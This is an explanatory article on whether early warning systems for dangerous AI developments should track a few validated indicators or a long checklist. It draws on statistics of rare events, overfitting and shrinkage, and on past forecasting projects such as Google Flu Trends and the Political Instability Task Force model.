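# Few or many indicators for early warning of dangerous AI developments

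## What warning indicators are and the two arguments about how many to use

An early warning system for artificial intelligence (AI) continuously monitors signs that a harmful development may be coming. These signs, called indicators, include new AI models' scores on tests of dangerous skills, reports of accidents and misuse, and layoff figures. Hospitals use similar systems for patients who may suddenly get worse, and governments use them for wars and banking crises. Designers of these systems must decide how many indicators to watch. Some people want a *sparse set*, a handful of indicators that are each kept because they improve forecasts. Others want a *sprawling set*, a long checklist of indicators included mostly because they seem relevant.

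### The vocabulary of warning

An *indicator* is something observable that people watch because it may change before a harm occurs. The harm is the *target event*. In *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether language models can think up informative forecasting questions, one target event is a recession in the United States within two years, and a possible indicator is a halt or fall in AI data-centre investment within six months. An indicator has to be specific enough for two people to agree on whether it has changed. Another candidate in the paper, whether the economy will "show signs of weakness", is too vague for that. Target events must be just as specific. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defined the target event for its forecasts, human extinction caused by AI, as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 before 2100, with AI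 as a proximate cause.

Suppose investment falls in March and a recession starts in November. The *lead time* between the warning and the event is then eight months. A fall in investment with no recession after it is a *false alarm*, and a recession that starts while investment is still rising is a *miss*. The *base rate* is the share of all cases watched in which the target event happens, so three recessions in 30 two-year periods make a base rate of 10 per cent. *Precision* is the share of warnings followed by the target event. If investment fell in five of those periods and a recession followed two of the falls, precision is 40 per cent.

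Many forecasting models give each case a risk score instead of a yes or no. Such models are usually graded by their *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it. *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* describes a scale from 0.5, for a test that cannot tell the cases apart, to 1, for a perfect test. A recession model with an AUROC of 0.8 would score a random period that led to a recession above a random period that did not four times out of five.

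An *out-of-sample test* checks a forecasting rule against data that was not used to build it. For example, an economist might build a recession rule from figures up to 2000 and then test it on the years since. An indicator that improves forecasts in such a test is a *validated predictor*. The test guards against *overfitting*, which is fitting a rule to chance patterns in past data, so that it does well on that data and worse on new cases.

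### Why a good rule can give mostly false alarms

In an invented case, an agency reviews 1,000 AI models, and criminals will later use ten of them in a serious attack. The agency's rule flags nine of those ten, but it also flags one in ten of the harmless models.

| | Attack follows | No attack follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No warning | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

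The rule is right about 900 models out of 1,000. Its precision is 9 out of 108, or about 8 per cent, so each correct warning comes with eleven false ones. Nothing has gone wrong with the rule. A tenth of 990 is simply a much bigger number than nine tenths of ten. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide here in any case: an agency that never warned about anything would be right 990 times.)

The general formula appears in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, a paper on the scores that hospitals use to spot deteriorating patients. "C-statistic" is another name for AUROC. Write *sensitivity* for the share of real events that the rule flags and *specificity* for the share of non-events that it correctly leaves alone. Then

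precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

The paper's own examples are far better than the invented rule, but their precision is still low when the condition is rare. For a score with 99 per cent sensitivity and 96 per cent specificity, the formula gives a precision of only about 34 per cent when 2 per cent of patients have the condition.

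AUROC does not show this problem. The rule in the table has an AUROC of 0.9, with ties counted as half. If attacks followed 500 of the 1,000 models instead of ten, the rule's AUROC would still be 0.9, but its precision would rise from 8 to 90 per cent. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* explains that AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so a model can score high on it even when few of its top-ranked predictions come true. Readers therefore also need to know how rare the event is to interpret a warning model's AUROC.

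### Three kinds of AI warning system

Developers set *capability thresholds*, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as model capabilities, fixed in advance, at which additional safety measures become necessary. The indicator is a test result, such as how well a model can instruct someone in acquiring a biological weapon. The threshold acts as a *trigger*, an indicator value that sets off a response agreed in advance. Some developers also try to build in lead time. One framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", meant to flag that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Koessler and colleagues call capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk, since the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model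 and how well society has prepared.

*Incident trackers* collect reports of harm that AI systems have caused or nearly caused. The European Union's AI Act, as Koessler and colleagues summarise it, obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents. A record of past harm is a warning only if small harms tend to come before large ones of the same type. Koessler and colleagues list near misses and small-scale harm among the data that could help a developer work out which capabilities would carry unacceptable risk.

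*Disruption dashboards* follow the effects of AI on society, so far mostly on jobs and growth. People who build them for roughly the same purpose already disagree about how many indicators to include. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) include monthly payroll data, which the lab treats as a source of early signals, and twelve national series that might show AI-driven explosive growth. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker that uses a single source, claims for unemployment insurance. Telecompaper's *California launches tool to monitor, track AI-related job losses* calls it an early warning system, but workers file claims after losing their jobs, so it can only give early warning of a later, larger wave of losses. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka,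 2026) reports that participants in a Brussels workshop settled on four priorities: vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in the structure of firms, and labour's share of national income.

### What "how many indicators" can mean

The phrase can refer to three different numbers, and people who argue about how long a list should be do not always mean the same one.

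The easiest count is the number of indicators someone collects. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's growth tracker has twelve. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of an AI takeoff, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence.

The number of indicators tracked can differ from the number used to make a decision. The lab weighs all twelve series together and finds no decisive evidence of takeoff. A finance ministry could use the same tracker but tie its response to one series, such as the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and treat the other eleven as background. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) go further in separating tracking from decisions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, they recommend watching indicators in five areas, from reasoning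 ability to investment in computing power, but caution against treating them as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses.

The number of indicators that carry independent information is the hardest to count. Hyman and colleagues sort California's claims by two measures of AI exposure, one based on what AI could do in an occupation and the other on observed use. In September 2026 the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell by about 4.4 per cent on the first measure and 9.1 per cent on the second. These two results provide less information than two independent indicators would, because both come from the same claims and a general change in layoffs would move them together. A checklist of fifty indicators may contain only a few independent signals, and nobody can tell how many from the list alone.

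### The argument for few

1. An indicator belongs in the system only if it improves forecasts of new cases.
2. Rare events leave too few cases to test many indicators.
3. Untested indicators do harm.
4. Indicators that have passed a test go on working.

Therefore a warning system should rest on a sparse set of validated predictors.

Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) observed in *The perils of policy by p-value* that large statistical studies of conflict had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance for anticipating the onset of war. An association is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one as strong in the data at hand. Significance does not measure how much the association will improve the next forecast.

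Dai and colleagues give one way to measure the improvement, the *value of information*: the uncertainty about the target event before the indicator's outcome is known, minus the uncertainty that one should expect afterwards. Let *p* be the probability of the target event beforehand and *q* the chance that the indicator event happens. Let *p*₁ be the probability of the target event if the indicator event happens, and *p*₀ the probability if it does not. Then

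value = H(*p*) − *q*H(*p*₁) − (1 − *q*)H(*p*₀), where H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*).

In a hypothetical case where the chance of disaster starts at 10 per cent, a sign with a one-in-five chance of appearing, which would raise that figure to 30 per cent if it appeared and lower it to 5 if it didn't, is worth about 0.064 bits. A sign that would raise the figure to 90 per cent, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, is worth about a twenty-fifth as much. People who draw up a checklist by asking what would be alarming tend to fill it with signs of the second kind. When McCaslin and colleagues had eight skilled forecasters rate possible signs of AI-caused extinction, the top sign reached 6.3 per cent of the maximum possible value and the fifth only 1.4 per cent.

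Cases are scarce because the events are rare. In the invented table, the agency has only ten attacks from which to learn what comes before one, however many harmless models it reviews. With enough candidate indicators, some will match those ten attacks by chance. For the largest AI dangers, there are no cases at all. Sarma and colleagues point out that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, has not arrived, so nobody has a track record in predicting it.

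As for harm, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), a proposal for choosing early warning signs of major AI advances, concedes that wrongly chosen signs could waste resources and draw attention away from more important issues. An untested indicator that can set off a response also adds false alarms. The last premise is that a validated predictor, which worked on cases that were new when it was tested, will also work on cases that are new now, with different AI models and different users.

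### The argument for many

1. Danger can come by several routes.
2. Nobody knows which route it will take.
3. A miss costs more than a false alarm.
4. People can use a long list without being swamped.

Therefore a warning system should watch a sprawling set that covers all the routes.

The routes Koessler and colleagues mention include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of human control over AI systems. A test of a model's knowledge of pathogens reveals little about its skill at breaking into a power grid. In a related criticism, the review of company frameworks says the framework it quotes monitors risk by capability levels and should add other kinds of indicators.

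The builders of a warning system can't simply choose the best indicator for the most likely danger, because they don't know what route the danger will take. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that people who have thought hard about it would choose differently from one another. The skilled generalist forecasters tended to value signs of concrete harm, while the AI experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human aims. The samples were tiny, and the experts were far more worried than the forecasters to begin with. Sarma and colleagues conclude that combining several imperfect signals matters more than finding a single definitive one.

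Cremer and Whittlestone argue that it is better to spend slightly too much on signs that turn out to mean nothing than to miss the chance to anticipate a major impact, and they suggest a low bar for what counts as a warning sign. With eleven false alarms for each correct warning, as in the table, acting on every warning is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than eleven times as much harm as a needless response, provided that the response prevents the attack. A catastrophe seems likely to exceed that ratio. Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing argument that the harms of excessive precaution, such as research that nobody pursues, are spread out and hard to count, and that people can justify almost any amount of spending by appealing to catastrophe.

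*Artificial Canaries* starts from the observation that people have limited time and attention for tracking AI progress. Supporters of long lists answer that good organisation can overcome this limit. For example, *QB4AIRA* (2023), a large bank of questions for assessing AI risk, arranges its questions as a decision tree. The assessor begins with the broad question in each category, then either works through all the questions beneath it or moves on to the next category.

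Most of the argument for few indicators concerns how many should enter the decision, while most of the argument for many concerns how many to collect. Someone building a warning system could therefore, in principle, accept much of both without contradiction. Whether that works in practice depends on whether the arguments' premises are true. The following sections test those premises, starting with how adding predictors affects a forecast when there are few cases.

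## Overfitting: how adding predictors can worsen a forecast

The argument for few indicators depends on the assumption that rare events leave too few cases to test many of them. The same problem arises in *regression*, a standard forecasting method that fits a weighted sum of predictors to past cases. Adding predictors provides more information about each case, but it also means estimating more weights from the same data. Errors in those weights can worsen the forecast more than the extra information improves it.

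### Bias and variance

Suppose a government knows how much 50 cities lost to AI-enabled fraud and wants a rule for forecasting losses in other cities. Even the best possible rule will miss by some amount, because losses depend partly on luck. Statisticians call this part of the error *noise*. A rule can also be wrong because it is too simple. If it ignores how many residents bank online, it will tend to underestimate losses wherever most people do, whichever 50 cities the government happened to study. That is *bias*. *Variance* is the error that comes from having seen these 50 cities and not another 50, which would have led to somewhat different weights. For squared errors, the three add up:

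expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

A relevant predictor usually reduces bias and adds variance. An irrelevant one just adds variance.

### What each extra coefficient costs

The weight that a regression gives to a predictor is its *coefficient*. With *p* fitted coefficients and *n* past cases, the expected squared error on a new case is

σ²(1 + *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1)),

where σ² is the noise, the average squared error of a forecaster who knew the true weights. With 50 cities and four predictors, this comes to 1.09σ². With 30 predictors it is 2.58σ², so errors in the weights now do more damage than the noise.

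The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that the outcome is a weighted sum of the predictors plus noise of constant size, and that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. It also assumes that the predictors follow a joint normal (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero, that *n* is greater than *p* + 1, and that the forecaster uses *least squares*, which picks the weights that give the smallest total squared error on past cases.

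*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof. Under these assumptions least squares has no bias, so all the error beyond the noise is variance. For a given table of past predictor values **X**, the estimated weights vary around the true ones with covariance σ²(**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹. Averaged over the samples the forecaster might have drawn, (**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹ equals Σ⁻¹/(*n* − *p* − 1), where Σ is the covariance of the predictors. Predicting a new case from the same population introduces a factor of Σ, which cancels Σ⁻¹. Each of the *p* coefficients therefore adds σ²/(*n* − *p* − 1), and the expected error beyond the noise is σ²*p*/(*n* − *p* − 1).

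The comparison between four and 30 predictors isn't quite fair, because σ² differs between the two rules. Whatever the other 26 predictors could have explained counts as noise for the four-predictor rule. With 50 cities, those 26 have to remove about 58 per cent of the noise that the first four leave for the longer list to forecast better. With 500 cities, they would only have to remove about 5 per cent. So the same long list of indicators may be a mistake with 50 cases and a good idea with 500.

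Normally distributed predictors are close to the best case. Mourtada (2019) proved in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that the variance term is at least σ²*p*/(*n* − *p* + 1) for any distribution of predictors, so the total for 30 predictors and 50 cases is at least 2.43σ². The total can be far higher with skewed predictors. Many real indicators have most values near zero and a few enormous ones, and those few cases have a large influence on the weights. In examples with 100 cases and ten predictors, Tipton (2026) found in *Designing for Prediction* that skewed predictors raised the penalty by about a third on average, compared with a design in which every case had equal influence.

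The error grows without limit as the number of predictors approaches the number of cases. With 50 cases, it is 5.4σ² for 40 predictors, 49σ² for 48, and infinite for 49. *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2011) shows that the expected error can become finite again once there are at least two more predictors than cases. Many sets of weights then fit the past perfectly, and the expected error is finite if the forecaster picks the set with the smallest weights overall. The resulting forecast is biased, however, because small weights understate real effects.

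### Searching among many candidates

All of this applies even if every predictor is relevant and the forecaster chose the list before seeing any data. Using the data to choose the list creates a separate problem.

If an analyst tests 100 worthless indicators for an association with past events at the usual 5 per cent level, about five will look significant. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 per cent. An analyst who keeps only those five has what looks like a sparse set, and if there are plenty of cases, the error formula gives it a low penalty for having only five coefficients, even though all five indicators are worthless. The important number here is how many indicators the analyst tried, which the finished list doesn't show.

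The statistician David Freedman demonstrated the effect in 1983 with a table of random numbers, 100 rows by 51 columns, treating one column as the outcome and the other 50 as predictors. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, repeated the exercise with 40 rows and 20 predictors. They used *stepwise selection*, a common procedure that adds and removes predictors according to significance tests. When the procedure kept a predictor, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that predictor's effect included the true value, zero, only 42 per cent of the time.

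Selection also distorts real effects. In another simulation, one predictor had a weak true effect of 0.05. When stepwise selection picked it, the average estimate was 0.168, more than three times the true value. With only 40 cases, a weak effect usually passes the test only if chance has exaggerated it. An indicator found by searching past data will therefore tend to perform worse in future than it did in that data, even if its effect is real.

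An out-of-sample test is a good remedy for this, since each of the five survivors has only a one in 20 chance of passing it. But the test requires enough events to set some aside, and it becomes weaker if analysts keep reusing the same reserved cases until something passes.

### Why the number of events matters most

The error formula applies to outcomes measured on a scale, such as money lost. Warning systems mostly forecast whether something will happen, and for such forecasts the total number of cases can be very misleading.

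In the previous section's invented example, attacks followed ten of the 1,000 AI models an agency reviewed. The agency compares the average test score of those ten with the average of the other 990 to learn whether scores are higher before attacks. If scores are equally spread out in both groups, the variance of the difference is proportional to 1/10 + 1/990, or 0.101. Reviewing another 99,000 harmless models would lower that figure only to 0.100, but it would be about half as large, 0.051, if attacks had followed 20 of the original 1,000 models.

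Having few events also makes the search problem worse. Suppose 10 of 110 candidate indicators are useful, and about five of the 100 worthless ones pass the tests by chance, however many events there are. With enough events, the tests might detect eight of the useful indicators, so most of those that pass would be useful. With fewer events, the tests might detect only two, and most of the indicators that pass would be worthless.

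According to *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, the traditional rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten events for each predictor parameter (each coefficient to be estimated). With too little data, a model overestimates the risk for new patients it ranks as risky and underestimates it for the rest. *Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model* treats ten as a useful guide, not an absolute threshold, and notes that newer methods also consider how common the outcome is and how well the model should perform.

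Under the rule of ten, the agency's 1,000 cases support a single predictor. Conflict researchers have more events, but not many more. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) used data with 109 outbreaks of instability in 5,421 country-years (one country observed for one year), enough for about ten predictors.

### Two large forecasting projects

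*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the most thorough test of whether thousands of predictors beat a handful. The test, a sociology project called the Fragile Families Challenge, used data from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. The organisers supplied 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Participants had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the main caregiver had lost a job. They saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers judged the 160 valid entries on families whose outcomes nobody outside the study had seen.

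The score was the *out-of-sample R²*, which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than always predicting the average, and negative for one that is worse. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers also ran a simple regression with four predictors: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the child's birth, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others.

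The results on yes-or-no outcomes are particularly discouraging for anyone building a warning system, because errors were large for the families in which the event occurred and small for the rest. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives an eviction rate of 6 per cent in the data open to participants, which means they had at most about 130 evictions to learn from.

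The challenge does not show that long lists of predictors must cause overfitting. *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* describes entries that cut down the variables with the lasso, a method designed to prevent overfitting, so the best entrants had largely avoided the problem. But they found little in the other 12,938 variables that the four did not already provide. Salganik and colleagues add that predictability may differ for other outcomes and data.

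Google Flu Trends is a clearer case of overfitting. The service used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness, so that health officials would not have to wait about two weeks for official figures. Its developers tested 50 million search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 data points from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. They had over 40,000 candidate terms for every data point. Some of the best matches were about high school basketball, which is unrelated to flu but also happens in winter. The developers removed such terms by hand. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual seasons.

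Google revised its Flu Trends model in 2009. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) reports that in early 2013 the new version was predicting more than double the share of doctor visits for flu that the CDC reported. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. A simple projection from old CDC figures had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's model.

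Overfitting explains only part of this failure. Google kept changing its search engine during those years, for example by suggesting further searches to people who typed in symptoms, and this may have increased the searches that the model counted as signs of flu. The search data was still useful, since a model that combined it with the delayed CDC figures had an average error of 0.23, lower than either source alone. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Twitter*, a response to comments on their work, stressed that such problems are not inherent in projects that use very large datasets.

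### The reply from shrinkage and averaging

Statisticians who favour long lists have a good argument that the penalty in the error formula applies to least squares, which lets every coefficient take whatever value best fits the past data, while other methods constrain the coefficients.

*Ridge regression* chooses the weights that minimise

(total squared error on past cases) + κ × (sum of the squared weights).

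If κ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. As κ rises, the weights shrink towards zero and the forecasts move towards the average. This adds some bias but greatly reduces variance. The *lasso* instead penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which also shrinks the weights but sets some to exactly zero, dropping those predictors. Forecasters usually set the strength of the penalty by *cross-validation*. They fit the model on part of the data, score it on the rest, repeat with different parts and keep the penalty that scores best.

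*Model averaging* avoids picking a single list of predictors. Lukacs and colleagues fitted a model for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of their 20 random predictors and weighted each model by how well it fitted for its size. They then averaged each predictor's coefficient across all the models, counting it as zero in models that left the predictor out. The resulting 95 per cent intervals included the true value about 96 per cent of the time. For the weak but real predictor, the average estimate was 0.031, much closer to the true 0.05 than stepwise selection's 0.168.

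Tipton shows how much difference shrinkage can make on real data, using records of smartphone behaviour from 620 people to predict how sociable they are. The lists of predictors are randomly ordered and differ in length, and the scores are out-of-sample *R²*.

| Number of predictors | Least squares | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.009 | 0.032 |
| 100 | −0.171 | 0.079 |
| 600 | −155 | 0.051 |
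| 1,821 | not defined | 0.088 |

With 600 predictors, the squared error of least squares was 156 times that of guessing the average. Ridge regression beat the average every time and did best with all 1,821 predictors. It can use so many because it shrinks their coefficients, which limits how freely they can fit the data. By Tipton's calculation, at the weakest signal for which ridge could be expected to beat the average, the 1,821 predictors act like about 30 freely fitted ones. Applying a rule that a warning system should never use more predictors than it has cases would have discarded useful information here.

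The best method depends on how the useful information is distributed among the predictors. Ridge regression suits many predictors that each contribute a little. In Tipton's simulations, the lasso did much better when only one predictor mattered and somewhat worse when the useful information was spread across all of them. A forecaster with few cases often can't tell which situation applies.

The bigger limitation is that the forecaster must use the same scarce data to estimate how much to shrink the coefficients. *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem with a model that predicted patients' blood pressure from seven variables. With 262 patients, the estimated shrinkage factor, by which every coefficient is multiplied, was 0.94, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With 50 patients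 the estimate was 0.78, but the interval ran from 0.43 to 1.21, so the data were compatible both with cutting the coefficients by more than half and with increasing them. The paper also simulated yes-or-no outcomes with 20 predictors, 15 of them unrelated to the outcome, and between 2.5 and 25 events per coefficient. It concluded that shrinkage helps on average but can fail badly in a particular dataset, and that it is least reliable when overfitting is most severe.

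This matters more to the people running a warning system, who have only one history to learn from, than to a statistician comparing methods over hundreds of simulated datasets.

With ten or more events per candidate predictor, shrinkage modestly improves a method that already works tolerably. Below ten, *How to develop a more accurate risk prediction model* recommends exploring shrinkage methods and advises against stepwise selection. Riley and colleagues quote earlier research which held that a careful modeller could manage with as few as 2.5. These figures are for medical models with perhaps a few dozen candidates, and Tipton's example had a measured outcome for all 620 people, so neither justifies using hundreds of predictors with a handful of events. Even at 2.5 events per predictor, the invented agency with its ten attacks could consider only four indicators. If a catastrophe has never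 happened, there are no events to use in cross-validation, and neither the lasso nor any other method can estimate weights from the record.

*How to develop a more accurate risk prediction model* notes that incorporating outside evidence from earlier models and expert opinion directly into the estimation may give better predictions than ridge or the lasso. The forecast then depends heavily on how good the experts are.

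### Equal weights and checklists

A forecaster can avoid errors in fitted weights by giving every predictor the same weight. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares regression with this simpler method, which puts the predictors on the same scale, orients each so that a higher value points towards the outcome, and adds them up. The table gives the correlation between forecast and outcome for three groups of people, with the fitted weights tested out of sample.

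| What was forecast | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than fitted weights in the two small groups and clearly worse in the large one, as one would expect from the tradeoff between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased, because no real set of predictors is exactly equally important, but they have no variance from fitting. The bias is also often small. For example, if two predictors are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first double and a score that counts the second double still have a correlation of 0.8. According to Dawes, fitted weights start to do better at about 15 or 20 observations per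 predictor.

A checklist that counts how many indicators have changed has no fitted weights, so it can't overfit in the sense of the error formula, however long it is. Dawes recommends equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome, which is the position of anyone trying to warn of an AI catastrophe.

The method needs predictors that really are related to the outcome, however. Dawes gives a formula for the correlation between an equally weighted sum and the outcome. If the *M* indicators are uncorrelated with one another, it reduces to

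(sum of the indicators' separate correlations with the outcome) / √*M*.

Five useful indicators, each with a correlation of 0.3, together reach a correlation of 0.67. Adding 45 worthless ones leaves the numerator unchanged but raises the denominator from √5 to √50, so the correlation falls to 0.21. The share of the variation that the checklist explains falls from 45 per cent to 4.5 per cent, even though nothing has been fitted.

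Mistakes about direction also do damage. If one of the five useful indicators enters the sum the wrong way round, the correlation drops from 0.67 to 0.40. Such mistakes are easy to make: a rise in reported AI accidents might mean that AI is becoming more dangerous or that companies have become more honest. Near-duplicates are a problem too, because a danger that shows up in nine similar items counts nine times. And a checklist can bring the search problem back in if its designers chose the items by looking at what preceded past disasters, or set the number of items needed for an alarm so that it would have caught them. (A checklist that raises the alarm when any single item changes has a further problem with false alarms, which grow more frequent as the list gets longer.)

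Dawes argued that experts should pick the items, because they are much better at knowing what to look for than at combining the information. In one study he cites, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long patients would survive, but a regression on the individual features they had recorded did. Doctors in that field had watched the disease run its course many times. Experts who choose warning signs for an AI catastrophe have never seen one, so it is much less clear that they know which features to record.

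## The four-variable model of political instability

Since 1955 there have been well over a hundred cases of countries collapsing into civil war or losing their democracies, and scholars have proposed far more causes than can easily be tested against so few cases. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), began looking for the predictors that matter in 1994, at the request of US Vice President Al Gore. Marshall (2008), a member of the group, reports in *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States* that the group's public data dictionary lists more than 1,200 indicators. In 2010 Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published the group's main forecasting model, which has four variables, in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*.

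### Building the model from matched cases

The model forecasts the onset of instability in a country that has been stable. Instability includes civil wars that kill at least 1,000 people in total and at least 100 a year. It also includes "adverse regime changes", which are mostly rapid shifts from democracy towards autocracy but can also be revolutions or the collapse of central government. Genocides and mass killings of political opponents count too, though nearly all began during another crisis. Events in the same country that overlapped or came less than five years apart count as a single episode.

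By this definition there were 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, in about 7,500 country-years, for a base rate of 1.9 per cent. The task force wanted a lead time of two years, so it needed data from two years before each onset. That ruled out 24 episodes, mostly in newly independent countries, and left 117.

Because there were so few onsets, the researchers borrowed a design that doctors use to study uncommon diseases. For each onset, they randomly picked three stable countries from the same region and year. If an African country became unstable in 1969, for example, they compared its 1967 data with that of three African countries that stayed stable from at least 1965 to 1971. This gave 351 stable cases, called controls. They then drew two more sets of 351 and repeated the analysis with each.

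The design saves a lot of data collection, but onsets make up a quarter of the cases in each sample, compared with one in 50 in the world. A model fitted to the sample therefore gives risks that are far too high unless someone corrects them. The task force did not make this correction in its early work, as *Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001) pointed out. *State Failure* (King, 2005) gives the example of Brazil, whose published risk was 72 per cent when the model implied 11. Goldstone and colleagues made the correction when they estimated risks for the 2010 model.

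Their samples are also easier to predict than the real world, and no correction removes this difference. Every control had to stay stable for at least four years after the year of its data, so the samples leave out countries that became unstable slightly later.

To find the weights, they used *conditional logistic regression*. Each country gets a score *s*, which is a weighted sum of its predictors. In a group of one onset and three controls, the model's probability that country 1 is the one that became unstable is

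e^(*s*₁) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + e^(*s*₃) + e^(*s*₄)).

The method picks the weights that make the actual onsets as probable as possible. Anything that adds the same amount to all four scores, such as the region or the decade, cancels out. The model therefore can't detect that Africa is riskier than Europe, only what distinguishes an African country that became unstable from its neighbours that did not.

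The researchers judged a variable by whether it helped to tell onsets from controls. They dropped some statistically significant variables because including them made no appreciable difference to accuracy. This is close to the first premise of the argument for few indicators, except that the researchers judged the variables on the same cases they used to fit the model.

### What the four variables measure

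*Regime type* has five categories, based on how a country chooses its chief executive and how freely people can take part in politics. Full autocracies repress participation and have no real contest for chief executive. Full democracies have free elections and open, well-established participation. Partial autocracies have one element of democracy without the other, such as competitive elections but tight control of political activity. In partial democracies, voters choose the chief executive in competitive elections that are not fully fair, or participation is not fully open.

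The fifth category is partial democracy with *factionalism*, in which polarised blocs pursue narrow interests and refuse to compromise. Goldstone and colleagues give Venezuela in the early 2000s as an example.

*Infant mortality*, relative to the world average for the year, is a rough gauge of living standards. The third variable is whether at least four bordering countries have major armed conflicts. The last, *state-led discrimination*, is whether any minority group faces the most severe level of political or economic discrimination in a data set called Minorities at Risk.

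The table gives an *odds ratio* for each variable, which is the number by which that risk factor multiplies the odds of an event. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 37 would raise a risk of 0.2 per cent to about 7 per cent.

| Risk factor | All onsets (95% interval) | Civil wars | Adverse regime changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 (2.5–16) | 7.0 | 17 |
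| Partial democracy with factionalism | 37 (14–101) | 29 | 157 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 (2.2–18) | 2.7 | 13 |
| Full democracy | 2.7 (0.7–10) | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| High infant mortality | 6.6 (2.9–15) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Four or more neighbours in conflict | 22 (3.4–142) | 17 | 1.1 |
| State-led discrimination | 1.9 (1.1–3.5) | 3.2 | 0.6 |

The baseline for the regime types is full autocracy, and high infant mortality compares a country at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th. The low risk for full autocracies is slightly misleading on its own because, as Marshall points out, autocracies tend to have high infant mortality, which the model counts separately. Only the richer ones therefore get the lowest risk scores.

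Some of these numbers are very imprecise. The interval for countries with four or more neighbours in conflict runs from 3.4 to 142 because only 11 of the 117 onsets happened in such countries. The researchers also tried other cutoffs and the plain number of neighbours in conflict. They chose four because it gave the best accuracy, so the choice may partly reflect chance.

The model is also larger than "four variables" suggests. Regime type alone needs four coefficients, plus a fifth for a few countries in transition, which brings the model's total to eight. That gives about 15 onsets per coefficient, well above the minimum of ten set by a rule of thumb in medical statistics. But the rule counts every candidate variable, including rejected ones, and the paper's partial list of rejected variables has 38 entries. With the four that were kept, that makes fewer than three onsets per variable tried.

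### Why longer lists did not help

The model correctly classified about 82 per cent of both the onsets and the controls. The researchers had set the cutoff so that the two rates would be roughly equal. All three sets of controls gave almost the same results, so the accuracy did not depend on which stable countries were drawn. But the 117 onsets were the same each time, so the repetition gives little evidence of how well the model would classify new onsets.

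Goldstone and colleagues had expected a useful model to need many variables, along with their rates of change and the interactions between them, and had expected different kinds of instability to need different models. The 38 variables they list as rejected include income per head, economic growth, inflation, inequality, ethnic diversity, the share of young people in the population, corruption and oil exports. None of the 38 was statistically significant when added to the four in the model.

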